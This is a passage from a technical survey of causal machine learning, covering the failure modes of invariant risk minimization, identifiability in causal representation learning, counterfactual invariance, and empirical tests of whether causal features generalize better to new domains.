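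Large networks make the penalty even less effective. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that a small training error is enough to make the IRMv1 penalty small. A network with more parameters than training images can often reduce its training error almost to zero whichever features it uses, so its penalty will be small too. In their run on Colored MNIST, the penalty approached zero by the end of training, but the network did worse in the test environment than networks trained with modified penalties that stayed higher.

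### Failures of the criterion

A better algorithm could in principle fix all of these problems. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study what happens with a perfect algorithm and unlimited data. In their model, the label is +1 or −1. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Others, which they call environmental, have averages that depend on both the label and the environment. The input is a mixture of the two kinds.

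"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" gives a sharp threshold for linear mixtures. If there are more training environments than environmental features, exact IRM recovers the best invariant predictor, apart from degenerate cases. If there are as many environments as environmental features, or fewer, the solution with the lowest error always uses some environmental features, provided the environments' averages are linearly independent.

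Suppose, for example, that there are two environments and two environmental features. For images labeled +1, the features average 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second. The signs are reversed for images labeled −1, and all noise has variance 1. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum averages 4 for images labeled +1 in both, so it satisfies IRM's condition exactly. A third environment where the features average −2 and 1 for those images would show that the sum is unstable, because it would average −1 there.

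The sum can also be the better predictor. If a single invariant feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the label, with the same noise, it is right 84% of the time, while the sum is right 99.8% of the time in both training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy IRM's condition and beat the best invariant predictor in training.

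IRM takes the invariant solution with the lowest error, much as some successors of invariant causal prediction pick the most accurate invariant subset. With too few environments, it therefore gives a wrong answer instead of an empty one.

The threshold also suggests why Colored MNIST was a favorable test. It has one environmental feature, color, and two training environments. A collection of wildlife photographs might vary in vegetation, light, camera and season, each of which takes many numbers to describe. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved their own guarantee for the linear case, but the number of environments it requires can grow with the size of the raw input. In their experiments, two environments were often enough, and they left the nonlinear case open.

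For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that appears invariant in training but isn't. Within each training environment, the environmental features cluster around certain averages. The predictor's representation outputs only the invariant features inside these clusters and all the features outside them. When there are many environmental features, almost no training examples fall outside the clusters. With a thousand such features and a suitable cluster size, fewer than one in ten trillion do. The penalty is therefore practically zero. But nearly all the data from a sufficiently different environment fall outside the clusters, where the predictor is identical to one produced by ordinary training. If the environmental features' link to the label is also strongly reversed in that environment, the predictor gets about 97% of cases wrong.

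This proves that IRM's objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find one. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap. Any method that learns from finitely many environments has the same gap, though, because its data contain nothing from the regions between them. Closing the gap requires an assumption about how features behave outside the training data, which invariance within the data can't provide.

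Even knowing all the invariances is sometimes not enough. Kamath and colleagues describe a case where each of two features has a fixed relation to Y when used alone, but no rule that uses both is invariant. The first feature always predicts equally well. The second predicts better in environments where it varies more. If it varies a lot in all the training environments, IRM picks it. In the worst environments, it hardly varies and is nearly useless. Its loss rises from below 0.47 to almost 0.50, the loss from always predicting zero, while the first feature's loss is 0.47 in every environment. If the two features are the causes of Y, the environments in this example also change Y's mechanism, so the example is stronger evidence against using invariance to guide prediction than against the causal account behind it.

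Kamath and colleagues also ask when invariance in training carries over to new environments. Suppose a few numbers describe each environment, and the probabilities are analytic functions of those numbers (very smooth functions whose values in any small region determine their values everywhere). Then almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariances, at least when inputs and targets take finitely many values. If the functions are merely continuous, an invariance can hold across infinitely many training environments and still fail in a new one, because the pattern may change outside the training range.

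### Photographs and later repairs

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the broadest comparison with ordinary training. They tested fourteen methods on seven image collections, training on all but one environment of each collection and testing on the one left out. They trained 58,000 models in total. The table gives average accuracy under three ways of choosing the settings.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
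|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 63.2% | 62.0% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.7% | 66.9% |

Most of the gap in the first row comes from one collection, DomainNet, whose environments are visual styles such as paintings, clip art and quick sketches. IRM scored 33.9% there and ordinary training 40.9%. On Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photographs, where one might expect scenery to matter most, IRM scored 47.6% and ordinary training 46.1% in the first comparison, a difference that means little given the variation between repeated runs. In the last comparison, IRM scored 50.5% and ordinary training 53.0%.

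Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. In their own results, however, a method called CORAL led by 1.8 points under the second way of choosing settings, though no improvement over ordinary training was statistically significant. Replacing a small network with a larger one improved ordinary training by 3.7 points. *ERM++* (2023) later improved ordinary training by over 5% on five collections by using the training data better and choosing better settings.

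These comparisons are weaker evidence against the criterion than they seem. In the 2020 version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every collection except Colored MNIST, a change of environment alters the images but probably not the relation between image and label. A drawing of a dog looks different from a photograph of one, but both are labeled "dog". Where that relation is stable, ordinary training already has the right target, so IRM has little to remove. The two students in Arjovsky and colleagues' closing dialogue concede something similar about labels that people assign by looking at the picture. The comparisons do show that IRM gave no reliable advantage on the photographs that researchers had been using to test such methods.

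Later repairs fit the same pattern. Yoshida and Slavakis compute the penalty separately for each training example before averaging, then weight differences between environments more heavily to imitate environments more extreme than those in the data. On Colored MNIST, ordinary training scored 30.9%, IRMv1 64.7% and the more stable of their two versions 68.1%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, the scores in the same order were 76.7%, 75.5% and 75.9%. On VLCS, which combines four sets of photographs, they were 57.7%, 58.4% and 58.4%. A drawback of the new penalty is that when Y is noisy, it isn't zero even for the correct invariant rule, because individual examples still miss their targets.

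In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) address how to choose λ. They build on a version of IRM whose penalty comes from image restoration, where a similar quantity removes noise while keeping edges sharp. Instead of fixing λ in advance, they train a second set of parameters to make the penalty as large as possible while training the predictor to keep the total low. This outperformed the version with a fixed λ "in most situations". The user no longer has to choose λ, but the method can't distinguish a spurious feature from an invariant one if both behave the same way in every training environment.

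Yoshida and Slavakis ran a simulation to measure how quickly similar environments become a problem. They used a linear model with five causes and five effects of Y, and two training environments that differed in how much the causes and effects varied. A rule that gave the causes no weight would have an error of exactly 1 in its weights on the causes. As the environments became more alike, IRMv1's error rose from 0.49 to 0.80 and then to 1.42. With the better of the two repairs, the error stayed at 0.22 and then rose to 1.01.

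## Can a system learn the causal variables themselves?

Invariant risk minimization looks for a combination of raw inputs that predicts one target stably. Causal representation learning aims to recover all the causal variables behind the raw data, along with the mechanisms that connect them. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out the problem. They write the observations as

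X = G(S1, …, Sn)

X could be the pixels of a kitchen video. S1 to Sn are hidden causal variables, such as the litres of water in the kettle and the number of cups on the tray. G is the unknown process that mixes them into pixels, in this case a camera. The learner observes only X. If it could recover the amount of water and the number of cups, it could run an invariance test on them.

### Sparse changes

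Schölkopf and colleagues propose that a small change in the data usually comes from a change in only a few mechanisms. They call this the Sparse Mechanism Shift hypothesis. One of their examples compares weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both. If a model first describes the altitudes and then the temperature at each altitude, only the first part differs between the countries. If it first describes the temperatures and then the altitude at each temperature, both parts differ. A learner can therefore prefer the description in which fewer parts change.

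Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, turn this preference into a score for candidate causal graphs. If the hypothesis holds, the score identifies the whole graph with high probability. A method of this kind has to assume something about the changes, because learning is impossible if they can be arbitrary.

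The same preference could help a learner choose its variables. When a finger moves and an object falls as a result, many pixels change at once, but a model of the finger and the object needs only one outside change. The hypothesis won't hold everywhere. For example, a hospital that merges with another may get new patients, equipment and staff in the same month.

### Why a single environment is not enough

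Suppose the hidden variables S1 and S2 are independent, and each follows a bell curve with variance 1. Now define two other variables:

- A = (S1 + S2) / √2
- B = (S1 − S2) / √2

A and B are also independent bell curves with variance 1. Any image that a camera produces from S1 and S2 could equally be a function of A and B, so no amount of data from this environment can show which pair is the real one. The same problem arises for independent variables with any continuous distribution, because one can stretch them into bell curves, mix them as above and undo the stretching. As Schölkopf and colleagues note, infinitely many solutions fit such data equally well.

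A second environment can help. Suppose an intervention raises the variance of S1 to 4 and leaves S2 alone.

| Variables | First environment | Second environment |
|---|---|---|
| S1 and S2 | variances 1 and 1, correlation 0 | variances 4 and 1, correlation 0 |
| A and B | variances 1 and 1, correlation 0 | variances 2.5 and 2.5, correlation 0.6 |

The system has changed in one way when described by S1 and S2, but when it is described by A and B, both variances have changed and a correlation has appeared. The sparse-change hypothesis therefore favors S1 and S2.

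Causal variables are identifiable if the data and assumptions determine them up to stated ambiguities. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual standard, which is recovery up to permutation and invertible transformations of each variable. Each learned variable must be an invertible function of exactly one true variable, but the variables can be in any order and the functions can be any invertible ones.

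In the kitchen, one output would then track the water and another the cups, but someone would still have to work out which was which. The water output might be the number of litres, its square, or the space left in the kettle. Any of these shows whether two kettles hold the same amount. But the number of minutes per unit of output may not be constant, because a straight-line relation to litres becomes a curve when the output is litres squared. The output also doesn't determine the size of a change, since a transformation can stretch one part of the scale and compress another. A system designed to ignore small differences in water would therefore need a separate definition of "small".

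A weaker standard, block-identifiability, requires only that the method separate one group of variables from the rest. The variables within the group may stay mixed.

### Separating content from style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, prove a result of this weaker kind for a common way of training image networks without labels. An engineer makes altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or recoloring it, and trains the network to give the copies similar outputs. Researchers call these alterations data augmentation.

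The theorem divides the hidden variables into content c and style s, and makes these assumptions:

- Each image is x = f(c, s), where f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the image determines both content and style.
- The altered copy is x′ = f(c, s′). Its content is exactly the same, while a random selection of the style variables has changed.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and when it does, it can take any value close to its old one.
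- The hidden variables are continuous, and their probability density is smooth and positive almost everywhere.
- The engineer knows how many content variables there are.

Unlike much earlier work, the theorem doesn't require the hidden variables to be independent. It even allows content to cause style, but not the reverse, because changing the style would then change the content too.

The network is a smooth function g that outputs one number between 0 and 1 for each content variable. Training minimizes

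average of ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term measures how much the outputs for the two copies differ. H is the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when they spread evenly over the available range. Without the entropy term, the network could give the same output for every image.

The proof has three steps:

1. Some function achieves the best possible value of both terms at once, by reading off the content and spreading it evenly over the range. Any other function that minimizes the total must therefore also give identical outputs for the two copies and spread its outputs evenly.
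2. Suppose such a function depended on a style variable somewhere. Because it is smooth, it would depend on that variable throughout a small region. The variable sometimes changes within that region, so the outputs for some pairs would differ, which contradicts step 1.
3. The function therefore depends only on content. It also can't lose any content, because a smooth function that merged different contents could not spread its outputs evenly over a range with the same number of dimensions.

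With unlimited data and perfect training, the outputs thus contain all the information about content and none about style beyond what the content reveals. In simulations with five content and five style variables, the learned features explained at least 98% of the variation in content. They explained only 6% or 7% of the variation in style when the variables were independent, but 80% when content caused style, because content then helps to predict style.

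Content is whatever the alterations leave unchanged, so the engineer determines it by choosing the alterations. The theorem doesn't show that this content is what matters. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the role of the alterations using computer-generated images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a cow. The table shows how well they could predict three properties of the scene from the learned features. The score is the share of correct answers for object class and the share of variation explained for the other two properties.

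| Alteration | Object class | Background hue | Spotlight position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Color distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

With small crops alone, the network learned the background color but nothing useful about the object. Its accuracy in identifying the object's class was 0.14, the same as guessing among seven classes. Under the theorem, the result should have been better, because cropping doesn't change the class, so the class should have counted as content. Apparently, the network could match the copies more easily by background color. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that real alterations break several of the assumptions. Distorting the colors, for example, produces images that the original process could never have generated.

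Using both alterations made the class perfectly predictable. The researchers conclude that the combination isolates class as the only content, but the score of 0.93 for the spotlight suggests that the features also contained information about the lighting.

They urge particular care in medical imaging. An engineer who recolors photographs of skin lesions treats color as style, and a network trained on the recolored images may discard a color that a dermatologist would need. The engineer can't detect this from the training objective, because it doesn't include a diagnosis or any other target.

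### Two extra environments for a causal graph

Finding the causal arrows is easier when the variables are already known. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves that data from one base environment and two auxiliary ones can be enough to identify the whole graph, however many variables it has. The mechanisms may be arbitrary invertible functions, but the noise must be Gaussian, and the auxiliary environments must rescale its variance. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) removes the Gaussian requirement.

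The two-variable case shows how the newer proof works. Let X1 = S1 and X2 = f(X1, S2), where S1 and S2 are independent noise terms. The function f is the same in all three environments, but the noise distributions differ.

1. For each auxiliary environment, subtract the logarithm of its probability density from that of the base environment. The densities of X1 and X2 depend partly on how f stretches the noise, but this effect is the same in every environment and cancels.
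2. Calculate how fast each difference changes with X2. The answer is a product of two factors. One is the rate at which S2 changes with X2, which is the same for both auxiliary environments. The other depends only on S2 and the environment.
3. Divide the answer for the first auxiliary environment by the answer for the second. The shared factor cancels, and the ratio depends only on S2.
4. Check whether the ratio is independent of X1. It is, because S2 is. The corresponding ratio for X1 involves both noise terms, so apart from exceptional cases it is not independent of X2.

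This asymmetry shows that X2 is the effect. With more variables, the learner finds one with no effects of its own, removes it and repeats the procedure.

The theorem assumes that the graph has no cycles, that the recorded variables have no hidden common causes, and that separate influences don't cancel exactly. It also requires the noise in every variable to change in both auxiliary environments while the functions stay fixed, which is nearly the opposite of a sparse change. Invariant causal prediction would normally return nothing on such data. Montagna and Locatello show that a learner can tell from the data when some noise terms haven't changed, but they leave open how much of the graph it could still recover.

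The paper cites, for example, a well-known study of the minimum wage that compared New Jersey, where the wage went up, with Pennsylvania, where it did not. The two states provide a base environment and one auxiliary environment, so the theorem would need a third environment.

Both papers test the idea on simulated data. With two variables and three environments, Montagna's method nearly always found the right causal direction. It scaled to 50 variables when the relations were linear, but he tested nonlinear relations with at most five variables. The causal order estimated by Montagna and Locatello's method ruled out about 10% of the true arrows with three variables and 30% with 20, while four methods designed for a single environment did no better than a random order. They present the algorithm mainly as a check on the theory.

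These results don't solve the kitchen video problem, because they start from recorded variables, not pixels. Montagna explains why a graph can be easier to find than hidden variables. Finding the graph requires knowing only which influences are zero, and a single well-chosen point in the data can be enough to determine this. Recovering hidden variables from an arbitrary mixture means undoing the mixture everywhere, and general results usually require more environments as the number of variables grows.

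### Symmetries that need not be causal

Methods for recovering hidden variables usually assume that the environments result from interventions. Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that this assumption often matters less than it seems to. On their account, most of these methods keep enough information about the observations and force part of the representation to respect a symmetry that the researcher already knows about.

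The symmetry differs from method to method. Two photographs of the same scene share the exact values of some hidden variables. Two environments may share only the distribution of those variables, and two moments in a video may share the rule by which the variables change. For invariant risk minimization, the symmetry is that the same predictor works equally well in every environment. Yao and colleagues derive 30 published identifiability results from one theorem of this form. The theorem requires that the symmetry break if the chosen part contains information about any other hidden variable.

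Yao and colleagues support the argument with an experiment on a causal chain, Z1 → Z2 → Z3. An ordinary intervention on Z2 would also affect Z3, but they replaced Z2 with new random values and left Z3 dependent on the old ones. They call this a "nintervention" because it makes no causal sense. It is like overwriting the recorded water levels with random numbers while the kettle boils the water actually in it.

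The method still recovered the two variables whose distributions had stayed the same. Its features explained 86% of the variation in Z1 and 87% in Z3, but only 7% in Z2. The method therefore needed the distributions to match, but the match did not have to come from a real intervention.

This weakens the second premise of the proposal, that invariance reveals which features causally affect the target. A feature recovered through a symmetry may be a cause, but the recovery doesn't show that it is. According to Yao and colleagues, any suitable symmetry is enough to find the variables, but finding the causal arrows between them often requires assumptions about causes, such as real interventions.

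Yao and colleagues' approach can still help with a causal question. They used videos of ants in groups of three to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. A network first had to recognize grooming in each frame, and its mistakes could bias the estimate, so they added a training penalty for differences in error between videos. In one setting, the average bias fell from about 100% of the true effect under ordinary training to 20% with a moderate penalty. Larger penalties eventually made the results worse.

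A researcher can also impose the wrong invariance condition. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, compare three causal structures. If a disease causes the symptoms, a good representation of the symptoms should have the same distribution in every hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. If the features cause the outcome, the outcome should instead have the same distribution everywhere given the features, which is the condition that invariant causal prediction tests. A third structure requires the features themselves to have the same distribution everywhere. Enforcing the wrong condition can remove information that predicts the outcome.

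Behnam and Wang's method weighs the three conditions during training and favors the one that an accurate predictor can come closest to satisfying. It found the true structure in simulated data and, on Colored MNIST, outperformed methods that use a fixed condition. Researchers no longer need to specify the structure in advance, but they still have to supply the three conditions the method selects from.

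### A light tunnel with five known inputs

Most tests of these methods use synthetic data, often generated to match the method's assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical device instead. It is a closed tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera, several light sensors and two rotating polarizing filters. A computer sets five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The methods have to recover these five true causal variables from the images and sensor readings.

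The physics is simple. The brightness of the pixels rises almost linearly with the lamp settings until the camera overexposes, and the filters dim the light by a factor that depends on the angle between them. An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could recover all five inputs from the images, so the images contain enough information to identify them.

Gamella and colleagues tested three methods, each from a different family. They also ran each method on data simulated from the same inputs, without the random noise of the real lamp, camera and sensors. The table shows results for two of the methods.

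| Method and measure | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method: correlation with true inputs (1 is best) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive method: errors in the causal graph (0 is best) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: fit to the matching input (1 is best) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest fit to a wrong input (0 is best) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method compares 10,000 images from an ordinary environment with 10,000 from each of five others, each with an intervention on one input. It did fairly well on the simulated images and failed on the real ones, which suggests that it can't handle measurement noise. CITRIS learns from sequences and also receives a record of which input the computer intervened on at each step. It failed on both kinds of data, so noise can't be the main reason for its failure.

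The third method looks for information that different instruments share. It recovered the three colors by comparing the images with readings from the lamp and light sensors. It did not recover the filter angles, even though one of the instruments it compared with the images measured the angle almost perfectly. The part of the network that processed the images had failed to detect the angles.

Gamella and colleagues searched widely for good settings, reran experiments from the original papers and consulted some of the methods' developers. They still can't rule out that a different network or more data would have made the second and third methods work. Implementation also mattered in Li and colleagues' experiments on a separate benchmark, where the benefit of a causal constraint depended strongly on the training task used with it, such as reconstructing an image or matching altered copies of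 it.

A failure in the tunnel is more informative than a success would be, because a method that can't handle five inputs and a lamp is unlikely to work in a setting as complex as a kitchen. But the experiment tests the methods only on how the variables mix to produce observations. The computer generated the causal relations among the five inputs to suit each method's assumptions, so the results can't show whether those assumptions hold for causal variables outside the laboratory.

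## Is every non-causal feature spurious?

A system that had recovered the right causal variables would still need a rule for choosing which of them to use. The proposal's first premise is that a system should track a feature only if it bears causally on the target. This rule would exclude smoke, which doesn't cause fire, but a fire alarm that ignored smoke would miss many fires. It would also exclude symptoms, which doctors need for diagnosis even though symptoms don't cause diseases.

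The rule can also fail in the other direction. Some causes of an outcome have unstable effects, and others are ones that people want left out of a prediction.

### Predicting causes from effects

Diagnosis is an anticausal problem because it predicts a cause, the disease, from its effects, the symptoms. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), many classifiers also predict causes from effects. The causal direction affects what a system can learn from unlabeled inputs. If the features cause the target, data on how often each feature value occurs carry no information about the mechanism that produces the target. If the target causes the features, such data may help. For example, two clusters of symptoms may point to two diseases before anyone has made a diagnosis. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) supports this prediction by reanalyzing results from three earlier studies.

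How well an effect predicts its cause often varies between settings, even when the mechanism linking them stays the same. Suppose 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have a disease. Night sweats affect 80% of people with the disease and 10% of everyone else, whether or not they smoke. In one clinic 90% of the patients smoke, and in another 10% do.

| What the doctor knows | Chance of disease, first clinic | Chance of disease, second clinic |
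|---|---|---|
| Patient has night sweats | 64% | 24% |
| Patient smokes | 20% | 20% |
| Patient smokes and has night sweats | 67% | 67% |
| Patient doesn't smoke and has night sweats | 14% | 14% |

Night sweats alone fail the invariance test. They also fit the proposal's definition of a spurious feature, because their correlation with the disease shifts while the disease's mechanism stays the same. Yet a doctor who relied only on smoking would give every smoker a 20% chance of disease, when the true figure is 67% for smokers with night sweats and 5% for smokers without them.

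Using both smoking and night sweats solves the problem, because smoking accounts for the difference in how common the disease is. The combination is stable as long as the mechanisms that produce the disease and the symptom stay fixed. A popular drug that suppressed night sweats would change the second mechanism and make the combination unstable.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives a similar example with skin cancer. A model trained on one population has to work in another with different skin tones, which change how one of the symptoms appears. A second symptom may or may not be affected. If it isn't, the causes of the cancer and that symptom form an invariant set, which can predict better than the causes alone. When there are no hidden common causes, the most predictive invariant set leaves out only the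 effects of the target whose mechanisms have changed and anything downstream of those effects.

Someone who only wants to predict would choose the larger set. But Kostin and colleagues point out that a few labeled cases from the second population can show whether the symptom behaves the same way there, while no amount of data from the first can. For linear models, they prove that the number of cases needed to pick the best candidate set is inversely proportional to its lead in accuracy over the others. Large shifts tend to produce large leads, so causal knowledge helps most when the populations differ a lot. No algorithm can reliably exploit a lead that is too small for the number of cases.

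### Correlations with a shared cause

Some useful features are neither causes nor effects of the target. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, use the example of tides and light at night. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Holding back the tide wouldn't darken the sky, so in statistics the correlation between the two counts as spurious. But it probably reflects a stable natural process, and Bell and Wang note that a model could predict tides reasonably well from the peak brightness at night. (The relation isn't a straight line, because tides are large at new moon as well as at full moon.)

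A tidal barrier or a street lamp next to the light meter would break this correlation without affecting the moon. If no environment contains such a change, the correlation doesn't shift, and night-time light meets neither the proposal's definition of a spurious feature nor its definition of a substantive one. The two definitions leave out features that are non-causal but stable, and the first premise would discard them all.

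### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Machine-learning researchers rarely use the statistical definition. Bell and Wang searched for papers about spurious correlations, spurious features and shortcuts, and classified the reasons 287 of them gave for objecting to a correlation. Some papers gave more than one reason.

| Objection to the correlation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't hold in new data | 126 | 44% |
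| It isn't relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human wouldn't use it | 53 | 18% |
| It isn't causal | 12 | 4% |

Several objections often apply at once. Bell and Wang describe a network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three hospitals. It had learned to rely on a metal token that technicians place on the patient, because both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals. The token is irrelevant to the diagnosis, a doctor wouldn't use it, relying on it may cause errors at a fourth hospital, and a wrong diagnosis could harm a patient.

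One objection can also apply to a feature when another does not. A borrower's postcode might predict default equally well in every city, and a lender could still have good reason not to use it. Night-time light predicts tides without causing them, but none of the other four objections obviously applies to it.

The 4% probably understates the influence of causal ideas, because Bell and Wang quote Arjovsky and colleagues, whose theory is causal, as an example of the concern with generalization to new data. They conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". That is fair for relevance and harm, which depend on what someone wants from the model, but less fair for generalization. Once someone has chosen which new data count, whether the correlation holds there is a matter of fact.

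### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, let the analyst decide what shouldn't matter and then work out what follows. The analyst names a variable Z, such as the genre of a film. X is the input, for example the text of a review, and X(z) is the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

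f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except in cases with probability zero. A predictor of star ratings that changes its answer when someone replaces "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" fails this condition, if genre is what shouldn't matter.

The condition compares two versions of the same review, but ordinary data contain only one of them. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for statistical signs that any counterfactually invariant predictor must show. These signs depend on the causal direction.

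Predicting star ratings from reviews is an anticausal problem, because the reviewer's opinion causes the text. Suppose 80% of romances and 40% of horror films in the data are good. A predictor that responds only to praise, and correctly classifies 90% of good films and 90% of bad films in each genre, will call 74% of the romances good but only 42% of the horror films. Its predictions are correlated with genre, even though changing the genre would never change a prediction. But among good films, it predicts "good" 90% of the time in both genres. In an anticausal problem, invariance should therefore show up as predictions that are independent of Z (here, genre) among cases with the same label.

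The causal direction is reversed when the target is whether readers vote a review helpful, since the text causes the votes. Book buyers might write more positive reviews and also vote more generously, which would link sentiment to helpfulness through the type of product. The parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect should then be unrelated to sentiment across all reviews. Among reviews voted helpful, they may be related to it, because a negative review that still won votes probably had other qualities that readers valued.

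| Source of the link between Z and the label | Predictions should be independent of Z |
|---|---|
| Any, if the label causes the features | among cases with the same label |
| A hidden common cause, if the features cause the label | overall |
| Selection of cases, if the features cause the label | among cases with the same label |

The last row also requires the assumption that, once Z is known, the part of the input unaffected by Z contains everything useful about the label. The two kinds of independence usually can't both hold, so an analyst who gets the causal direction wrong may enforce the wrong one.

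To test this, Veitch and colleagues trained a language model, BERT, with a penalty for violating one condition or the other. In the first experiment, they planted a meaningless signal in clothing reviews by altering the words "the" and "a", and trained the model to predict the review score. They then reversed the signal in each test review. The model changed its prediction in 1.4% of cases with the penalty that matched the causal direction, and in 2.8% at best with the other penalty.

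They also tried to make models trained on real reviews ignore sentiment, and tested this by swapping positive and negative adjectives. When the target was whether a product had the tag "Clothing", the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps. In the helpfulness task, positive sentiment went with the "helpful" label in 30% of the training reviews. On test reviews where that figure was 80%, an ordinary model did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty did better there, but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

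In a third data set, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The contradictions often contain words like "not", so a model can learn to rely on those words. The matching penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-affected group of examples, but the mismatched penalty did not improve it.

### What the analyst has to supply

These methods need data from only one environment, but the analyst has to choose Z and measure it, at least approximately. The mathematics doesn't determine that choice. For example, an analyst may rule out sentiment when predicting helpfulness, but sentiment is the best evidence available when predicting star ratings.

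The choice can also rule out a cause. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. The extra detail helps cause the votes, but sentiment affects it, so a predictor that is counterfactually invariant to sentiment can't use it. Veitch and colleagues prove that this restriction can reduce accuracy even when the excluded information is useful in every environment.

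Passing the statistical test doesn't guarantee invariance either. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing Z would change the prediction. One of their examples amounts to flipping two fair coins, Z and U, and predicting "yes" when they differ. Half of the predictions are "yes" whichever way Z lands, so the prediction is independent of Z, even though turning Z over always changes it.

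They also show that when all the variables are discrete, a counterfactually invariant predictor can almost never use any input that Z affects. If Z affects every input, the predictor must give the same answer to everyone. This result concerns exact invariance in almost all possible models, so it doesn't contradict the experiments, in which Veitch and colleagues reduced sensitivity without eliminating it. But they could measure the reduction only because they could alter the text directly.

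Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, drop the requirement to name Z and use differences between environments instead. Their example is a system that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied with the lighting, the condition of the cameras and the use of eye drops. Their method doesn't require anyone to list these factors in advance, but it assumes that they affect the photograph and not the disease, and that a hidden common cause links them to the disease with a strength that varies between clinics. For instance, staff might leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight.

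### A test on 16 prediction tasks

If causal features were the right ones to use for prediction, models restricted to them should hold up better in new environments. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks with data in tables, covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each data set came with several environments. They trained models in some and tested them in others, using three sets of features:

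- causal features, which almost certainly affect the target and which the target is unlikely to affect;
- arguably causal features, which include the first set and others that plausibly affect the target;
- all available features.

The task of diagnosing diabetes had 25 features, and its environments were racial groups. Four features were classed as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Another 13, such as obesity, were classed as arguably causal, and six, such as high blood pressure, as effects of diabetes.

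Models with all features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, both in the original environments and in new ones. In seven tasks, accuracy also dropped significantly less in the new environment with all features than with only causal ones. Hospital mortality was the only task where accuracy dropped less with causal features, and there the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

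Five tasks included features that were effects of the target. In the original environments, predictions from these features alone were no more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, and in two tasks they were extremely inaccurate in the new environment. Adding these features to the causal ones still improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. Invariant causal prediction selected any features as causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

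They also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. A few did better than the full set, all in a task that involved predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. All of these subsets left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is surely a cause of whether the pupil gets the answer right, so a model did better in a new environment by ignoring a cause.

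The strictly causal feature sets were a weak test of the theory. For hospital mortality they contained five of 7,491 features, and in seven of the 16 tasks the resulting models did little more than predict the more common outcome. The guarantee for causal predictors assumes that the data include all of the target's direct causes. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but argue that data of this kind seldom meet its assumptions.

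The arguably causal features come closer to a fair test. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compared the same three kinds of feature set on tasks from the same benchmark. The table gives average accuracy in new environments, without tuning. Risk extrapolation penalizes differences in error between training environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
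| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Training for the worst group | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

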